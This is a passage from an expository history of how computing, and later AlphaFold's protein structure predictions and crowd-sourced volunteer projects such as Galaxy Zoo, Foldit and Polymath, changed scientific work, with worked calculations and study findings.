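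The wait between runs could matter more than the machine's speed. If a program has ten mistakes and each run reveals one, a user who gets one run a day needs ten days to find them all, even if every run takes a minute. Distance made this worse. Several universities used a center in Los Angeles by telephone or mail. Records at Oregon State show that outside institutions had less than an hour a day to send data and that faculty had to travel to Los Angeles to correct their programs.

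### When only part of the work speeds up

By Amdahl's law, introduced earlier, making a fraction p of a project s times as fast gives an overall gain of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent on calculation. A computer that calculates 100 times as fast cuts the 90 days to 0.9, but the other 10 days remain. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it is about 9 times as fast.

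| Speed of calculation | Days for the project | Overall gain | Share of time on other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 100 | 1 time | 10% |
| 10 times | 19 | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 | 9.9 times | 99% |

Once a laboratory has its first computer, halving the time spent on everything other than computing saves five days, while switching to a computer ten times faster saves less than one day.

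### Weather forecasting

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out how to calculate the weather long before electronic computers existed. In a 1922 book, he used the laws of physics to calculate by hand how the air pressure at a place in central Europe would change over six hours. He calculated a rise of 145 millibars, about a seventh of normal air pressure, but the actual pressure had barely changed.

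*The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) describes a modern program that follows Richardson's method and produces the same pressure change he calculated, so his arithmetic was sound. When the starting winds and pressures are adjusted to balance each other, the change falls to less than 1 millibar. An electronic computer in 1922 would have given Richardson the same absurd forecast from his original data, only sooner.

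By the late 1940s, much of what he had lacked was available. Mathematicians had worked out how short the time steps must be. Weather services were sending up balloons with radio transmitters, which Shuman (1977), in *Numerical Weather Prediction*, considers the first barely adequate system for observing the upper air. The meteorologist Jule Charney had simplified the equations to leave out fast-moving waves that do not matter for the weather, which allowed longer time steps.

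In March 1950, Charney and four colleagues ran a very simple weather model, which treated the atmosphere as a single layer, on the ENIAC. They worked for 33 days and nights and produced four 24-hour forecasts. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, as long as the period it covered.

Very little of that time went into arithmetic. The four forecasts needed about a million multiplications and divisions, and at its top speed the ENIAC could do a million multiplications in under an hour. But its memory was tiny, so the team had to store intermediate results on about 100,000 punched cards, which people sorted and fed back in. John von Neumann estimated that the same work would have taken one person five years by hand. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, the ENIAC was about 100 times faster, at 96 hours, but this was far less than its speedup in arithmetic alone. The team thought that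 with a better routine for handling the cards, it could finish a forecast in 12 hours.

Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, recreated all four computer forecasts and compared them with a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast had a smaller average error in three of the four cases. On a score based on differences in pressure between places, which drive the wind, all four computer forecasts showed some skill and three were clearly better than the no-change forecast.

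Two years later, von Neumann's new computer at Princeton stored the numbers internally and made the same forecast in five minutes. But computer forecasts were not useful every day until 1958. The Weather Bureau, the air force and the navy set up a joint unit in 1954, and each agreed to supply a third of the staff and money, according to Shuman (1979) in *Weather Prediction*. Harper (2004), in *From ad hoc committee to (almost) operational NWP*, points out that this took much more cooperation between the three services than the research had.

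The unit began routine forecasts in 1955 with a more realistic three-layer model, but NOAA's *Our History* reports that forecasters could not use the results. Researchers had trusted such models because they reproduced a severe storm of 1950 fairly well, a success that Lynch calls something of a fluke. The unit went back to one layer, improved the mathematics and had the computer prepare the starting maps, which analysts had drawn by hand. The analysts had paid more attention to wind direction than to speed, which was good enough for a human forecaster but introduced errors into the calculation.

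By 1960, ten years after the ENIAC experiment, some computer forecasts of the upper air were better than those made by hand, but computer forecasts of conditions at ground level were not. Britain's Meteorological Office considered one-layer models inadequate and refused to use them, which is partly why it had no routine computer forecasts until the end of 1965.

Better use of the output could help as much as a better model. In September 1960, the American center formed a small group of meteorologists to work out rainfall amounts from the computer's predictions. Shuman reports that these forecasts improved sharply at once, then hardly at all for the next 15 years. Over about 20 years, the center's score for predicting winds at a height of about five and a half kilometers rose from 30% to 60% of the maximum. Faster machines contributed a lot to this by allowing finer grids. Halving the distance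 between grid points requires four times as many points and twice as many time steps, or eight times the computation. Even in 1979, most of the output went to human forecasters, who used it to write the public forecasts.

### Protein crystals at Cambridge

Crystallographers had been doing long calculations for years. They shine X-rays through a crystal and record a pattern of spots on film. Each spot corresponds to a wave, and adding up all the waves gives a map of where the electrons are, and therefore the atoms. Along one direction, the density at point x is

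density(x) = sum of Fₕ cos(2πhx − αₕ)

The strength of a spot gives the size of its wave, Fₕ, but the film does not record the phase, αₕ, which describes where the wave's peaks fall. From the 1930s, crystallographers summed the waves using boxes of printed strips that listed each wave's values, so an assistant only had to choose the right strips and add. The crystallographer Jenny Glusker ranks the field's calculations among the pioneering uses of stored-program computers.

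John Kendrew, who studied the muscle protein myoglobin, worked with the programmer John Bennett to put these sums on the EDSAC, and they published the method in 1952. Kendrew did not have a map of myoglobin until 1957, because the phases were still missing. In 1953 his colleague Max Perutz had found a way to get them by attaching heavy atoms, such as mercury, to a protein and measuring how the spots changed. Finding heavy atoms that attached in the right places took slow laboratory chemistry that computers could not speed up.

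The calculations then grew quickly. The number of spots needed rises with the cube of the detail, so going from 6 angstroms to 2 (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter) takes 3³ = 27 times as many. Kendrew's first map used about 400 spots, and the second, published in 1960, used nearly 10,000. The finer map also has about 27 times as many points, so adding every wave at every point would take 27 × 27 = 729 times as much work. Programs reduced the work by adding the waves in one direction at a time, but calculating the map by hand was no longer realistic.

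Assistants also had to measure how dark every spot on the film was, using instruments, for the plain protein and for each version with a heavy atom. Once the EDSAC's successor could handle the sums, this measuring made up a larger share of the total work. Around 1960 other crystallographers started building machines that measured the spots automatically. In 1960 Perutz published a coarser map of hemoglobin, a protein about four times as large, and he and Kendrew shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aldighieri and Malpassi credit the EDSAC with making sums on this scale possible, but the heavy atoms were just as necessary. Software could not reliably predict a protein's shape without a crystal until decades later.

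### Bubble chambers at Berkeley

In particle physics, the bubble chamber, invented in 1952, produced more data than people could look at. It holds a liquid that is about to boil. Charged particles leave trails of tiny bubbles in the liquid, which cameras photograph. Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley built one 72 inches long, filled it with liquid hydrogen and started using it in 1959.

The accelerator that supplied the particles could deliver a burst about every six seconds, or 14,400 a day. If a person needs a minute to examine the photographs from one burst and does this for seven hours a day, it takes 34 people to keep up with one day of continuous running. Most of the photographs show nothing new, but people have to examine them all to find the ones that do.

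Alvarez's group split the analysis into steps. Scanners, most of them women without physics degrees, looked for track patterns that physicists had taught them to recognize. An operator then lined up each interesting track on a measuring machine nicknamed the Franckenstein, after its designer Jack Franck. The machine followed the track and punched its coordinates onto cards. A computer reconstructed the tracks in three dimensions and tested which particles could have made them. Physicists examined the results, especially the events that fit no known explanation.

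If measuring and calculating took 90 days in the 100-day example and scanning took 10, scanning would be 92% of the work after the machines had sped up the rest. A rival approach, developed by Paul Hough and Brian Powell at the European laboratory CERN, used a moving spot of light to measure the photographs automatically, and its supporters hoped that computers would eventually do the scanning too. Alvarez thought people recognized patterns better than any program of the time and wanted to keep using human scanners. He could hire more of them, so his group's bottleneck depended on money and floor space as much as on technology.

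More data also gave physicists more chances to mistake a random bump in a graph for a new particle. In his 1968 Nobel lecture, Alvarez described a program by his colleague Gerald Lynch that drew many graphs from a smooth curve with random variation added. A physicist who believed a bump was a new particle had to pick the real graph out from the simulated ones, and often could not.

### Did computers go where people already calculated?

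The historian Jon Agar argued in 2006 that computers entered a science in this period only where people had already organized calculation by hand or with simpler machines. Crystallography is the clearest example, because the EDSAC did the same sums that crystallographers had done with printed strips. Particle physics also fits, because physicists had employed teams of scanners since the 1940s to search photographic plates for tracks, and Alvarez's group extended this division of labor.

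Weather forecasting fits this pattern less well. Weather services had clerks who plotted observations in a standard way, but forecasters relied mostly on experience and comparisons with earlier maps. Richardson had shown that weather could be forecast by calculation, but hardly anyone followed him for 25 years. A plan for the calculation was enough for computers to be adopted, even though no office was already doing it by hand.

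Aldighieri and Malpassi tested the idea on a much larger scale. For each of 26 fields, they compared the share of papers from 1940 to 1944 that mentioned manual or mechanical calculation with the share from 1960 to 1964 that mentioned computers. The earlier share accounts for 72% of the variation in the later one across fields, but only 36% across 252 narrower subjects. The comparison depends on keywords, and it cannot separate the effect of being used to calculating from the effect of having problems that suit calculation.

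They also compared universities that got a computing center early with those still waiting for one. Ten years after a center opened, output in the physical sciences had risen about 15% more in subjects that used to rely heavily on calculation than in the others, and citations per paper about 22% more. They attribute this to scientists in these subjects already having good problems and lacking only the means to solve them. The papers that used computers also tended to cite some unusually old and neglected work, as one would expect if researchers were returning to ideas that had once been impractical.

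### Simulation as a new kind of work

In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian of physics Peter Galison argued that computer simulation created a kind of scientific work that was neither theory nor experiment. His main example is the Monte Carlo method, which John von Neumann and others developed for nuclear weapons and ran on the ENIAC in 1948. To estimate how many neutrons get through a shield, a Monte Carlo program simulates one neutron at a time, using random numbers to determine whether it bounces, splits an atom or stops. After thousands of runs, the scientist counts the neutrons that got through and calculates a margin of error, much as an experimenter would, although nobody has measured a real neutron. Galison also argued that people from different fields could work together on such methods without agreeing about much else.

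Meteorology supports him, because in the mid-1950s Norman Phillips used the Princeton computer to simulate about a month of weather in a simplified atmosphere. He started with a nearly uniform wind and watched a realistic storm pattern develop. No one could have run that experiment on the real atmosphere or solved the equations on paper. Lynch's fake graphs at Berkeley are a smaller example, since most of the computing there processed real measurements. Kendrew's sums do not support him, because they turned measurements into a map in the same way as before.

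Simulation was common from the start. Aldighieri and Malpassi used language models to sort papers from 1950 to 1970 that mentioned computers. About 21% involved simulation or models of change over time, compared with 22% for plain numerical calculation and 19% for statistics. Agar and Galison can both be right, since Agar explains where computers arrived and Galison explains what some scientists did with them afterward.

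### Why biology and medicine lagged

Life and health scientists took up computers more slowly than physical scientists, even on campuses where everyone had access to the same computing center. Most of them had no calculations that were taking too long, because much of biology consisted of describing organisms and tissues in words and pictures, and doctors kept their records in prose.

Joseph November's history *Biomedical Computing* (2012) describes how a few enthusiasts tried to change this. In 1959, Robert Ledley, a dentist who had also trained in physics, and the radiologist Lee Lusted proposed that doctors could calculate the probability of each disease from a patient's symptoms. For example, if 1% of patients have a disease, and 90% of those patients and 10% of the rest have a fever, then out of 1,000 patients, 9 with the disease and 99 without it have a fever. A patient with a fever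 therefore has about an 8% chance of having the disease. The arithmetic is simple, but hospitals needed reliable figures for every disease and symptom, and few hospitals had collected them.

The National Institutes of Health began paying for computers in biology and medicine around 1960. Ledley and others hoped that access to computers would make biologists think more mathematically. A shared computing center suited people who could hand in a problem and come back the next day, but a physiologist recording signals from an animal's brain needed to see results while there was still time to change the experiment.

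The LINC suited this work much better. Wesley Clark and his colleagues designed this small computer in the early 1960s at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. One person could run it beside the experiment, feed in signals directly from the instruments and see them on a screen. According to November, computers succeeded in these laboratories more because engineers adapted the machine to biology than because biologists adapted their research to the machine. It helped that the first users already recorded electrical signals, which are easy to turn into numbers. In the summer of 1963, researchers from the laboratories chosen to try the LINC came to Massachusetts, learned to program it and assembled their own machines, so they went home knowing how to repair them.

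## How structural biology took up AlphaFold's predictions

Biologists who adopted the LINC still did their own experiments. Structural biologists instead got finished results in July 2021, when Google DeepMind released about 365,000 protein structures predicted by its AI system AlphaFold 2. A year later, the free database covered more than 200 million proteins. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that experimenters had solved roughly 130,000 different structures in the previous fifty years. There were therefore about 1,500 predictions for every experimental structure.

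### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred long. The chain folds up, and the protein's structure is the position of its atoms in the folded shape. The shape determines what the protein can attach to. HIV, for example, needs a protein called HIV-1 protease to multiply, and the drug saquinavir blocks that protein by fitting into a pocket in it.

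The order of a protein's amino acids is cheap to find because it follows from the DNA, but finding the protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order. It compares the protein with related ones in other organisms and looks for positions in the chain that tend to change together, which are probably close together in the folded shape. It learned from experimental structures how to use these patterns to predict the complete shape, and it often works well even when no similar structure has been solved.

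### An archive and a blind test

Structural biologists have shared their results in one public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have generally had to deposit a structure there before publishing a paper about it. AlphaFold was trained on structures from the archive. The archive also provided the field with standard file formats, so biologists could open a predicted structure in the software they already used for experimental ones.

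Structural biologists also had a test they trusted. Every two years since 1994, entrants in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have predicted structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of their true positions. A prediction with 75%, 90%, 95% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances scores 90, which CASP's assessors had long considered as good as an experiment.

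Through 2016, the winners' average scores rarely exceeded 40. The first version of AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. Independent assessors compared the predictions with answers the company had not seen, so biologists did not have to rely on the company's own tests.

### How a prediction supplies the missing phases

Crystallographers could use the predictions immediately. Kendrew and Perutz had used heavy atoms to find the phases that X-ray film does not record. Molecular replacement, now the usual method, takes them from a model of a similar protein. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* describes how researchers prepare a predicted model for this. The whole procedure has five steps:

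1. The researcher removes the parts of the prediction that are likely to be wrong and, if necessary, splits the rest into compact pieces called domains.
2. Software turns and shifts the model inside the unit cell, the small box whose contents repeat throughout the crystal, until the spots it would produce match the measured ones as closely as possible.
3. The software calculates each wave's phase from the model in that position.
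4. It combines these phases with the measured wave sizes to draw a map of the electrons.
5. The researcher corrects the model where it disagrees with the map, then repeats the calculation with better phases.

The map can reveal mistakes in the prediction because the wave sizes come from the experiment. But the phases borrowed from the prediction also make the map look more like the model than it should. Crystallographers therefore leave some of the measured spots out when adjusting the model, then check how well the finished model predicts them. R-free measures the error in those predictions, so a lower value is better.

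*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that structures from papers citing AlphaFold had worse R-free values than other structures. The crystals in those studies had also given less detailed data, and the difference in R-free disappeared among structures with equally detailed data. Researchers seem to have used AlphaFold on harder cases without lowering the quality of the results.

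Before AlphaFold, molecular replacement usually required an experimental structure that shared at least 30% of the new protein's sequence. Crystallographers used the method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without such a relative. Hill and Stein found that this gap fell below 10 points by early 2024. By then, more than half of the structures that researchers solved this way for proteins without a known relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% for proteins with a known relative. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, also reports successes in cases where every model from the archive had failed.

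### Reading the confidence scores

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, that estimates how accurately it has placed that amino acid relative to its neighbors. Users generally consider placements that score above 90 very reliable and treat those below 70 with caution. The main software packages for crystallography convert the scores into estimates of uncertainty, so they give less weight to the less reliable parts of the predicted structure.

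A second score, predicted aligned error, covers pairs of amino acids. It estimates how many angstroms one amino acid would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were aligned at the other. Suppose a protein has two domains joined by a flexible link. If both domains have pLDDT scores above 90 but the predicted aligned error between them is 25 angstroms, a user who checks only pLDDT would miss that the predicted angle between the domains is unreliable.

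An average score can also hide low-scoring regions. If 90% of a protein scores 95 and the rest scores 40, the average is 89.5, but the low-scoring part may be where a drug would have to bind. A low score does not always mean that AlphaFold failed, because some stretches of protein have no fixed shape to predict. Across human proteins, only 36% of amino acids score above 90, and 42% score below 70.

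### Checking predictions against crystals

A score of 90 also does not mean a 90% chance of being right. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with experimental structures to measure the errors at each confidence level. For each amino acid, they measured the distance between the predicted and experimental positions of its central carbon atom. For scale, neighboring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 angstroms apart.

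| pLDDT | Median error (angstroms) | Share more than 2 angstroms off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 | 5% |

The last row shows how much a protein's shape varies between different kinds of crystal. Even the most confident predictions were off by about twice that much. An error of 1 angstrom hardly matters to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it can matter a great deal to a chemist fitting a drug into a protein's binding pocket.

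Terwilliger and colleagues also examined side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the main chain and often carry out a protein's chemistry. In the 102 proteins with the best data, 20% of the side chains that AlphaFold predicted with reasonable confidence differed substantially from the experimental structure, and the X-ray data clearly ruled out about a third of those, or 7% of the total. For pairs of crystals of the same protein, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%. Errors were just as common among the amino acids that the original papers specifically discussed. These proteins were easier to predict than most, since 86% of their amino acids had confidence scores above 90.

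AlphaFold usually gives one shape for a protein, but many proteins work by switching between several. It also leaves out drugs, metal ions and other molecules that can change the shape when they attach. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, and changing one amino acid barely affects that comparison, so it tends to predict almost the same structure even if the change would stop the protein from folding. Google DeepMind built a separate model, AlphaMissense, to estimate which of these changes are harmful.

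Newer models address some of these gaps. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other kinds of molecules. The public AlphaFold database, which EMBL-EBI hosts with Google DeepMind, has added almost two million confident predictions of proteins joined together, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*. EMBL-EBI's page *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* listed over 260 million predictions in total in September 2026. Biohub (2026), a research organization, has released 1.1 billion predictions from its own models.

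The experimental archive holds about 250,000 entries and grows by about 10% a year, so most predictions will never have a matching experimental structure. The database originally left out viral proteins for safety reasons, but it now has a collection for viruses that might cause pandemics. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues sorted the ways these proteins join into 1,598 types and found nothing similar in the experimental archive for 471 of them. These may be the most useful predictions because nobody has seen proteins join in these ways before, but they are also the hardest to check.

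### What happened to experiments

Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental protein structures from 2017 to early 2024 and found that researchers deposited them at the same rate after AlphaFold's 2021 release as before, or slightly faster. This suggests that predictions did not replace experiments. More than 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data that researchers had collected after the release, so they were not all old projects. Experiments can show details that predictions leave out, though some scientists may have preferred to continue the work they were trained to do.

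Researchers who used AlphaFold seem to have solved more structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than a comparison group in structural biology. This could be consistent with Hill and Stein's result. Sun and colleagues linked about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers citing AlphaFold. If a fifth of the field produced 45% more structures and everyone else produced the same number as before, the total would rise by only 9%, which would be easy to miss.

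But AlphaFold may not have caused the whole difference. Hill and Stein cite a study by Yu that found highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records but could not rule out such differences. They also inferred AlphaFold use from citations, which probably overstates it. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published their study, had funding from Google DeepMind but says it kept full control of the methods.

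Findings differ on whether AlphaFold led experimenters to study less familiar proteins. Sun and colleagues counted a protein as novel if the archive held nothing closely related to it. The share of novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend.

In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) instead compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each AlphaFold predicted with high confidence. They estimate that full coverage raised a protein's structure deposits by 41%, and follow-up deposits on already solved proteins by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Much of the new work showed proteins in other shapes or attached to other molecules, information that AlphaFold 2 leaves out. Mohnen and Gans worry that AI systems trained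 on these experiments will learn more about familiar kinds of protein and little about the rest.

Sun and colleagues' estimate depends on the assumption that the old decline would have continued in a straight line. Mohnen and Gans avoid that assumption by comparing proteins within the same years, but their method misses any effect shared by well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins. It also cannot show that total output rose by 41%, since some of the extra work may have replaced work on other proteins. Both papers were still drafts in mid-2026, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

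### Papers, patents and drugs

Most people who use protein structures do not solve them. Hill and Stein measured the effect of AlphaFold's predictions on these users by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure in July 2021, for which a prediction added little, with proteins that had none. Over the following years, the number of papers on the unsolved proteins, excluding papers that reported structures, rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved group. The difference had reached 35 to 40% by 2024. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes an unrelated cause less likely. But the comparison does not show whether biologists did more research overall or moved some of it away from familiar proteins.

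One of these papers came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who studies how sperm and eggs fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold's structure of a little-studied sperm protein, Tmem81, suggested that Tmem81 joined two other proteins to form a group that Bouncer could recognize. The laboratory then confirmed this with experiments.

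Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found smaller effects on the number of papers than on experimental structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold published 2.5% more papers. Papers that built on AlphaFold received 28.9% more citations than ordinary work in structural biology and were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. As a group, though, the researchers were no more likely than others to have their work cited in clinical articles. Patents were 22.6 to 34.2% more likely to cite these papers and researchers. Other recent advances in the field had similar associations with papers and patents, so working with any promising new method may explain some of these differences.

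There is less sign of an effect on drug development. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether small molecules attach to particular proteins, an early step in finding a drug. Through 2024, these tests did not increase for previously unsolved proteins relative to solved ones. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep much of this work secret, so the result does not rule out a real increase.

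### Rapid uptake or a faster first step?

Crystallographers absorbed AlphaFold's predictions quickly, and within a few years were routinely using them to solve difficult structures. They already had trained staff and software, and their experiments produced new X-ray data that could expose a wrong prediction, so they did not need a separate group of reviewers.

Outside crystallography, the size of the database is a much weaker guide to its use. Google DeepMind claims that it has potentially saved "hundreds of millions" of years of research. That figure makes sense only if it includes structures that nobody would have tried to solve, since experimenters had solved about 130,000 in fifty years. Only 14% of the roughly 550,000 especially relevant proteins in Hill and Stein's sample were the subject of at least one paper in their data between 2017 and 2024, not counting papers on structures.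 Most of the predictions are therefore not yet part of anyone's research.

The lack of new drugs is weak evidence against AlphaFold because drugs take years to develop. Researchers first reported the structure of HIV-1 protease in 1989, and American regulators approved saquinavir, which targets it, in 1995. Those six years were unusually fast, since the process normally takes 10 to 15. Even at that speed, a drug based on a July 2021 prediction would not arrive until 2027.

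The number of early tests has also stayed flat, which is more informative because researchers could have started those much sooner. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists must first establish what a protein does and whether it contributes to a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Consistent with this, they found that disease research has increased on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved, and more drug tests may follow. A company's own expertise may also affect how soon it can use the predictions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson cite Tranchero's finding that drug companies with more in-house knowledge of a field made better use of AI-driven discoveries, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict.

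## Combining the work of many volunteers in mathematics and science

AlphaFold's predictions came from one company, with a confidence score for every part. A project open to the public gets contributions from thousands of strangers, and its organizers rarely know how skilled or careful each person is. The organizers can ask many people the same question and count the votes, rank every attempt with a formula, or let people build on each other's ideas in an open discussion.

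### Voting on galaxies

Galaxy Zoo, a website that opened in 2007, asked the public to sort pictures of galaxies by shape. Astronomers had often used color as a substitute for shape, because spiral galaxies tend to be bluer than elliptical ones. But color also depends on how many new stars a galaxy is forming, and some spirals are red.

*Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) describes a website where volunteers classified galaxies. Newcomers read a short tutorial and had to classify at least 12 of 15 test galaxies correctly. The site then showed them one galaxy at a time with six buttons, such as "elliptical" and "merger". More than 100,000 people made over 40 million classifications of 893,212 objects, an average of about 38 each. At five seconds per object, an astronomer could go through the whole collection once in about 1,240 hours, but doing so 38 times would take more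 than 20 years of full-time work. Having many classifications of each object allowed the team to estimate how certain each answer was.

Suppose each volunteer is right 70% of the time about whether a galaxy is a spiral, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that a majority of 11 volunteers is right is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. The total is about 92%.

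Now suppose that a fifth of the galaxies are misleading, perhaps because they are too faint to show their spiral arms. Each volunteer classifies 30% of these and 80% of the others correctly, for an average that is still 70%.

| Volunteers voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

With the shared bias, increasing the number of volunteers from 11 to 101 makes the result slightly worse, because the majority becomes almost certain to outvote anyone who is right about a misleading galaxy. Duplicate calculation failed in the table-making offices for the same reason.

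Galaxy Zoo's volunteers shared biases. They tended to call small or faint galaxies elliptical when they could not see spiral arms. They also reported more anticlockwise spirals than clockwise ones, by 18,946 to 17,571 among the galaxies on which they largely agreed. An astronomer had recently reported that spirals favor one direction, so this could have looked like confirmation. The team therefore showed volunteers mirror images, which should reverse a real excess, and found a bias toward answering "anticlockwise" that more votes on the original images would not have revealed.

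The team also gave more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority, then recalculated the results and the weights until they stopped changing. This reduces the influence of careless volunteers, but it also gives more weight to anyone who shares the majority's bias. A later round of the project, described in *Galaxy Zoo* (2016), based its initial weights on pictures with known answers, including 263 bright stars.

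Volunteers agreed well with professionals. Most of the volunteers' weighted vote was for elliptical in about 90% of the 15,729 galaxies that astronomers had classified as elliptical. For a stricter catalog, Lintott and colleagues kept only the objects on which at least 80% of the weighted vote agreed, about 36% of the total. Three experts had also classified some of the catalog's ellipticals, and they considered 92% of these to be elliptical or a closely related type. Most of the rest were spirals with a visible disk. Volunteers may have made the same mistake because they had all read a tutorial that didn't mention disks.

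Most Galaxy Zoo volunteers contributed little. The most common total was about 30 classifications, compared with an average of around 400, and a few people made more than 100,000. Activity rose after the team emailed newsletters, which suggests that some people had stopped and then returned. Because participation was so uneven, a few careless volunteers could badly distort the results. The later *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) excluded 543 people who had made 5.3% of all classifications. These volunteers kept reporting that images were faulty, probably because that answer skipped the remaining questions and brought up the next galaxy.

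### Scoring attempts in Foldit

If a formula can be used to identify a good answer, only one volunteer needs to find it, whereas in a vote that person would lose to ten who chose the same wrong answer. If 200 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a good solution, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

Foldit, an online game about protein folding, uses a formula in this way. Players bend and twist a protein on the screen, and the game scores each shape by its estimated energy, because proteins usually settle into low-energy shapes. The biochemist David Baker recalls in *Protein designer David Baker* that the game grew out of a screen saver that folded proteins on volunteers' home computers. Some volunteers wrote to say they could do better than the program.

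In 2011, Foldit players helped solve the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus, a relative of the HIV-1 protease that saquinavir blocks. Crystallographers had X-ray data but no starting model good enough for molecular replacement, the method described earlier for finding the missing phases. Enzymes of this family normally work in pairs, but this one had crystallized as a single chain, so its relatives were probably poor guides to its shape. Researchers tried the players' high-scoring models against the X-ray data, and one was close enough to work. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011) then published a detailed structure in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*. Their team included crystallographers and Foldit's developers.

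The X-ray data provided a separate check on the structure. The score alone could not have shown that the structure was right, because the energy formula behind the score is only an approximation. Since every player tries to improve the same score, an error in the formula can mislead them all.

Foldit players have also worked directly with experimental data. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a contest to fit a protein into a map of its electron density. A team of Foldit players produced the most accurate structure, ahead of trained crystallographers, undergraduates and automatic programs. But the contest covered only one protein, and the comparison left out the parts of it with no fixed shape. Crystallographers still had to supply the crystal and the measurements.

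### Proving a theorem in blog comments

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help him find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem concerns a kind of tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. It implies that marking any fixed share of the squares, even 1%, always completes a line if the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the existing proof relied on advanced tools from other fields, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

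According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, Timothy Gowers announced a solution within six weeks of starting the project, which became known as Polymath1. The group took until October 2009 to turn hundreds of comments into a paper, which it published under the name D.H.J. Polymath.

The number of participants depends on what counts as taking part. The website *an analysis of polymath 1* counts 133 contributors and more than 1,270 comments over 112 days. Michael Nielsen found 23 people with notable mathematical contributions on the project's timeline, which he warned was an imperfect guide. Scientific American reports that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. The discussion was open to everyone, but it mostly helped experts find each other and work together quickly.

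Newcomers also had a lot to read. If the 1,270 comments averaged 100 words, they came to 127,000 words. Reading that much takes more than ten hours at 200 words a minute, and mathematics takes longer. Anyone who joined late had to catch up alone or take up the time of people already working on the proof.

Some later projects stalled. Polymath5 did not solve its problem, a question about sequences of +1 and −1 called the Erdős discrepancy problem, but it contributed to the proof that Terence Tao found in 2015, according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Doing maths on the internet*. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) suggests two general difficulties that may help explain why such projects stall. A traditional research project usually has a few very hard problems, and incomplete progress on them is hard to turn into results. The Polymath format also needed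 people to review every contribution and fit it together with the rest.

### Accepting proofs from strangers

Checking a proof can take experts years. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how referees could not fully certify Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres, so he looked for a way to check it by computer. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Tao started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to test whether one of these programs, Lean, would let many strangers do research together.

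The project studied operations that combine two things to get a third. If ◇ stands for an operation, the commutative law is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and the associative law is x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether an operation that obeys the first must also obey the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

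One counterexample is enough to show that one law does not imply another. Let x ◇ y be the average of x and y, which is commutative. Then (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 8 is 4, but 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 8) is 2, so the commutative law does not imply the associative one. A computer search found 524 small multiplication tables that provided counterexamples to more than 13 million implications. About 37% of the implications were true, but only 10,657 of them needed a direct proof. The others followed by symmetry or by linking implications, since if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

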